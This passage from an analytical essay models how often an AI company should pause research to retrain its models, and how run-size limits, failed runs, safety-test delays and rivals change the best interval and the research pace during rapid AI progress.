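The length of the planning period matters more, because a longer period can justify pausing for a smaller improvement. Over $H$ days, pausing beats waiting if $m$ is above $H/(H-30)$, which is 2 for a company that looks 60 days ahead and 1.09 for one that looks a year ahead.

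### How often to retrain

Over a longer period, the company has to decide how often to train. Let $W$ be the number of days a run would take on the whole cluster, $T$ the number of days from one run to the next, and $g$ the daily growth in the research productivity that a newly trained model would have. Pausing for each run costs a fraction $W/T$ of the company's research time. Between runs its model falls behind by $g$ a day, so on average it is about $gT/2$ less productive than a new model would be. Compared with an imaginary company whose model is always up to date at no cost, research proceeds at a pace of

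$$\left(1-\frac{W}{T}\right)\left(1-\frac{gT}{2}\right), \qquad \text{which is largest at } T=\sqrt{\frac{2W}{g}}.$$

The training share at that interval is $W/T = \sqrt{Wg/2}$, and the loss from the ageing model is exactly as large. With invented values for $W$ and $g$, the formula gives:

| Cost of a run, $W$ | Daily growth, $g$ | Best interval | Training share | Research pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
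| 5 days | 0.4% | 50 days | 10% | 81% |
| 5 days | 1.6% | 25 days | 20% | 64% |
| 1.25 days | 1.6% | 12.5 days | 10% | 81% |

A company doesn't need to get the interval exactly right. In the first row, retraining every 25 or every 100 days would lower the pace only from 81% to 76%.

Training continuously on a constant share of the cluster works less well, at least if research is proportional to compute. Each model is already one interval out of date when it arrives and two intervals out of date when the next one replaces it. With the values in the first row, the company's best choice would be to give training 17% of the cluster and finish a model every 29 days, and research would run at 68% of the ideal pace. Using early checkpoints for research would close some of the gap.

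A growth rate of 0.4% a day compounds to slightly more than fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a similar figure, a 2025 guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei that algorithmic efficiency grows about fourfold a year. The estimates in Cunningham and colleagues' table of evidence range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold for the whole of training. If research productivity rose in proportion to efficiency, the best interval would be between 40 and 95 days.

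Research productivity may rise much more slowly than that. If the exponent is about 0.25, as in the AI Futures Model, a fourfold yearly gain in efficiency makes $g$ only 0.1% a day and doubles the interval to about 100 days. In Gan's scenario, productivity for a given amount of compute grows tenfold over 18 months, or 0.42% a day on average, with most of the growth in the later months. That scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgements, so it isn't independent evidence.

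Past behaviour implies a much lower $g$. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 would have taken about 35 days on all of its research and development compute. If OpenAI had combined them into one yearly run and timed it by this formula, $g$ would have been 0.05% a day, or about 21% a year. One would expect a low value, because OpenAI trained those models mainly for customers and people still did most of its research. Anthropic finished three models for internal use between July and October 2026, which would fit an interval of about a month if each model replaced the one before.

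### The training share as progress accelerates

Faster progress makes a model go out of date sooner, which raises the training share by favoring more frequent retraining, but it can also lower the share by reducing the compute each run needs. The share depends on the product $Wg$. If $g$ quadruples and $W$ stays the same, the share doubles. If $W$ also falls fourfold, the share returns to its original level, and the company trains four times as often as it did at the start.

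Cheaper runs use up efficiency gains, like Davidson's sixth doubling, so $W$ can't fall fourfold without some loss in $g$.

New chips reduce $W$ without that sacrifice. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the same research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. New chips also help in Dean's forecast. His company's training share halves between 2026 and late 2027, which would require $Wg$ to fall to a quarter of its starting value, and its chip stock grows almost fourfold over the same period. If the stock were fixed, the entire reduction would have to come from better algorithms.

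The formula becomes inaccurate when a model ages quickly, because it subtracts the same amount of productivity every day instead of the same percentage. Correcting this lengthens the first two intervals in the table only slightly, to 53 and 28 days. With the correction, the best training share approaches 50% as progress speeds up but never exceeds it, because a company that trained for longer than it did research would hardly use its models.

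Davidson's starting conditions are close to this ceiling. If a training run takes the whole cluster 100 days and productivity doubles every month in step with algorithms, a company that had to train from scratch should retrain about every 204 days and spend 49% of its time on training. That share is nearly the half Davidson assumed, but research would run at only 11% of the ideal pace. Under those conditions, the amount of compute a run takes matters far more than its timing.

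The interval between runs is one version of Ord's generation time. If the interval kept halving, from 50 days to 25 to 12.5 and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into 100 days, which would meet his condition for growth without limit by a finite date. But $T$ can't be shorter than $W$, so if every run needs some minimum amount of compute, generation time has a minimum too. Ord expects such a minimum, and suggests that governments require companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check.

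*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a formula for the speed limit. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the ratio between how much an improvement raises later research productivity and how much harder it makes further progress. With a delay of $\tau$ before a successor is ready for use, even unlimited research effort can't make a small lead grow faster than

$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}}{\tau}.$$

If $\mathcal{R}$ is 2 and the delay is 50 days, a lead can double at most once every 50 days, no matter how many researchers the company runs. Cutting the delay to 12.5 days would let the lead double four times as often. So once research is fast enough, using chips to shorten the delay helps more than using them to run extra researchers.

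### Limits on the size of one run

Pausing research works only if the whole cluster can join a single training run. Companies have mostly scaled up training by using more chips. The original transformer trained on 8 chips for 12 hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 16,000 chips for roughly two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. But using more chips means moving more data between them each second, which limits how many can work effectively on a run of a given length. A cluster may also be spread over several sites, or include chips that are better at running models than at training them.

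If the training run could use only a third of the cluster in the 120-day example, it would take 90 days. The rest of the cluster would produce two doublings in that time, and the total over the 120 days would be $2+m$, so retraining would beat waiting only if $m$ exceeded 2. If the run could use only a quarter of the cluster, the new model would arrive on the last day.

A limit on how much of the cluster a training run can use does more damage as progress speeds up. Suppose a run needs 5 days of the whole cluster's compute but can use only a fifth of the cluster. It lasts 25 days, and at $g=1.6\%$ the best interval between new models is also 25 days, so the company would always be training. Each model would be 25 days out of date when it arrived. After correcting for percentage growth, research would run at 44% of the ideal pace, compared with 66% if the whole cluster could pause and train.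 Pausing research on the remaining chips would gain nothing, because the run couldn't use them.

### Failed runs and safety tests

Large training runs sometimes fail. Sevilla and colleagues note that broken hardware and bugs can force developers to discard a half-finished run. According to Meta's log for its OPT language model, the team couldn't train for more than a day or two at a time on 128 machines because so many failures needed manual fixes. Saved checkpoints limit how much work is lost when a machine breaks, but they may not help if the training recipe itself was bad.

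Suppose the run in the 120-day example has a 20% chance of producing a useless model, in which case the company goes back to its old one. Pausing now then beats waiting only if $m$ is above 1.42, up from 1.33. A failed run wastes the same amount of chip time whether the company pauses research or splits its chips evenly, but if it pauses, it finds out a month earlier and still has time to try again. If the company instead repeats failed runs until one succeeds, the average time per successful run in the interval formula rises from 5 days to 6.25, and the best interval lengthens only from 50 days to 56.

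Safety tests before a new model starts work add delay, though they may use few chips. There seems to be no public figure for how long they take at AI companies. If they took 30 days, and the old model did research in the meantime, pausing would give $1+2m$ doublings in the 120-day example, so it would beat waiting only if $m$ exceeded 1.5. The half split would give $2.41+m$ under the square-root rule and would no longer be the best of the three for any value of $m$.

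Over many runs, a fixed testing delay doesn't change the best interval between training runs, but it makes every model older by the time it is put to use. Thirty days of tests would slow research by about 11% at $g=0.4\%$ and 38% at $g=1.6\%$. With that delay, a company that retrained every 12.5 days would have two or three models in testing at any time. It would face growing pressure to shorten the tests just as its models were improving fastest.

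One option from the AI Futures Project, which Gan analyses, would deliberately impose a delay by requiring companies to do their research with nine-month-old models. At $g=0.4\%$, this would cut research to about a third of its pace with a new model. At $g=1.6\%$, it would initially cut research to about 1% of that pace, though $g$ would then fall because slower research finds fewer improvements. So a fixed lag would restrain a company much more during an explosion than before one.

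### Rivals

A company that pauses research falls behind a rival that doesn't. In the 120-day example, it is one doubling behind on day 30 and catches up on day $30m/(m-1)$, which is day 90 for $m=1.5$ and day 60 for $m=2$. If it expects the race to be decided before then, it should keep doing research. A company that is far enough ahead can pause for 30 days without losing its lead. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing. Leads between companies in the same country may be much shorter.

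Competition can also push a company to train sooner. Customers and investors compare finished models and can't see algorithms a company hasn't used yet. Sevilla and colleagues argue that when many developers start at different times, the one whose run is closest to the best length will have the most compute-intensive model in any given quarter. Pausing research also sets a company back less if ideas leak between companies, because it can use some of its rivals' discoveries in its next run.

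### Better recipes from waiting

So far, the 120-day example has used the same $m$ whenever the run starts, but a company that waits can train with better algorithms. Suppose $m$ would be 1.35 for a run that starts today, and grows by $g$ for each day of research before the run. At $g=0.4\%$, the best plan is to do research for 15 days and then pause to train, but this gives less than 1% more progress than pausing at once. At $g=1.6\%$, the best plan is to wait 49 days, which produces 5.7 doublings, compared with 4.05 for pausing at once.

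Those extra doublings depend on whether discoveries made on small models still work on large ones. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, calls this a crux in the debate about whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimated gains of 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier, so small tests may miss some of the most valuable improvements.

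If only half of the expected daily gain carried over to full scale, waiting 49 days would still produce about 4.4 doublings. If none of it did, the company would end up with 3.5 doublings, fewer than if it had trained at once or never trained. Waiting therefore relies on the gains from the company's small experiments carrying over, which it can confirm only by training at full scale. Improvements to its existing model that take little compute would make the wait easier, but they wouldn't show whether those gains carry over.
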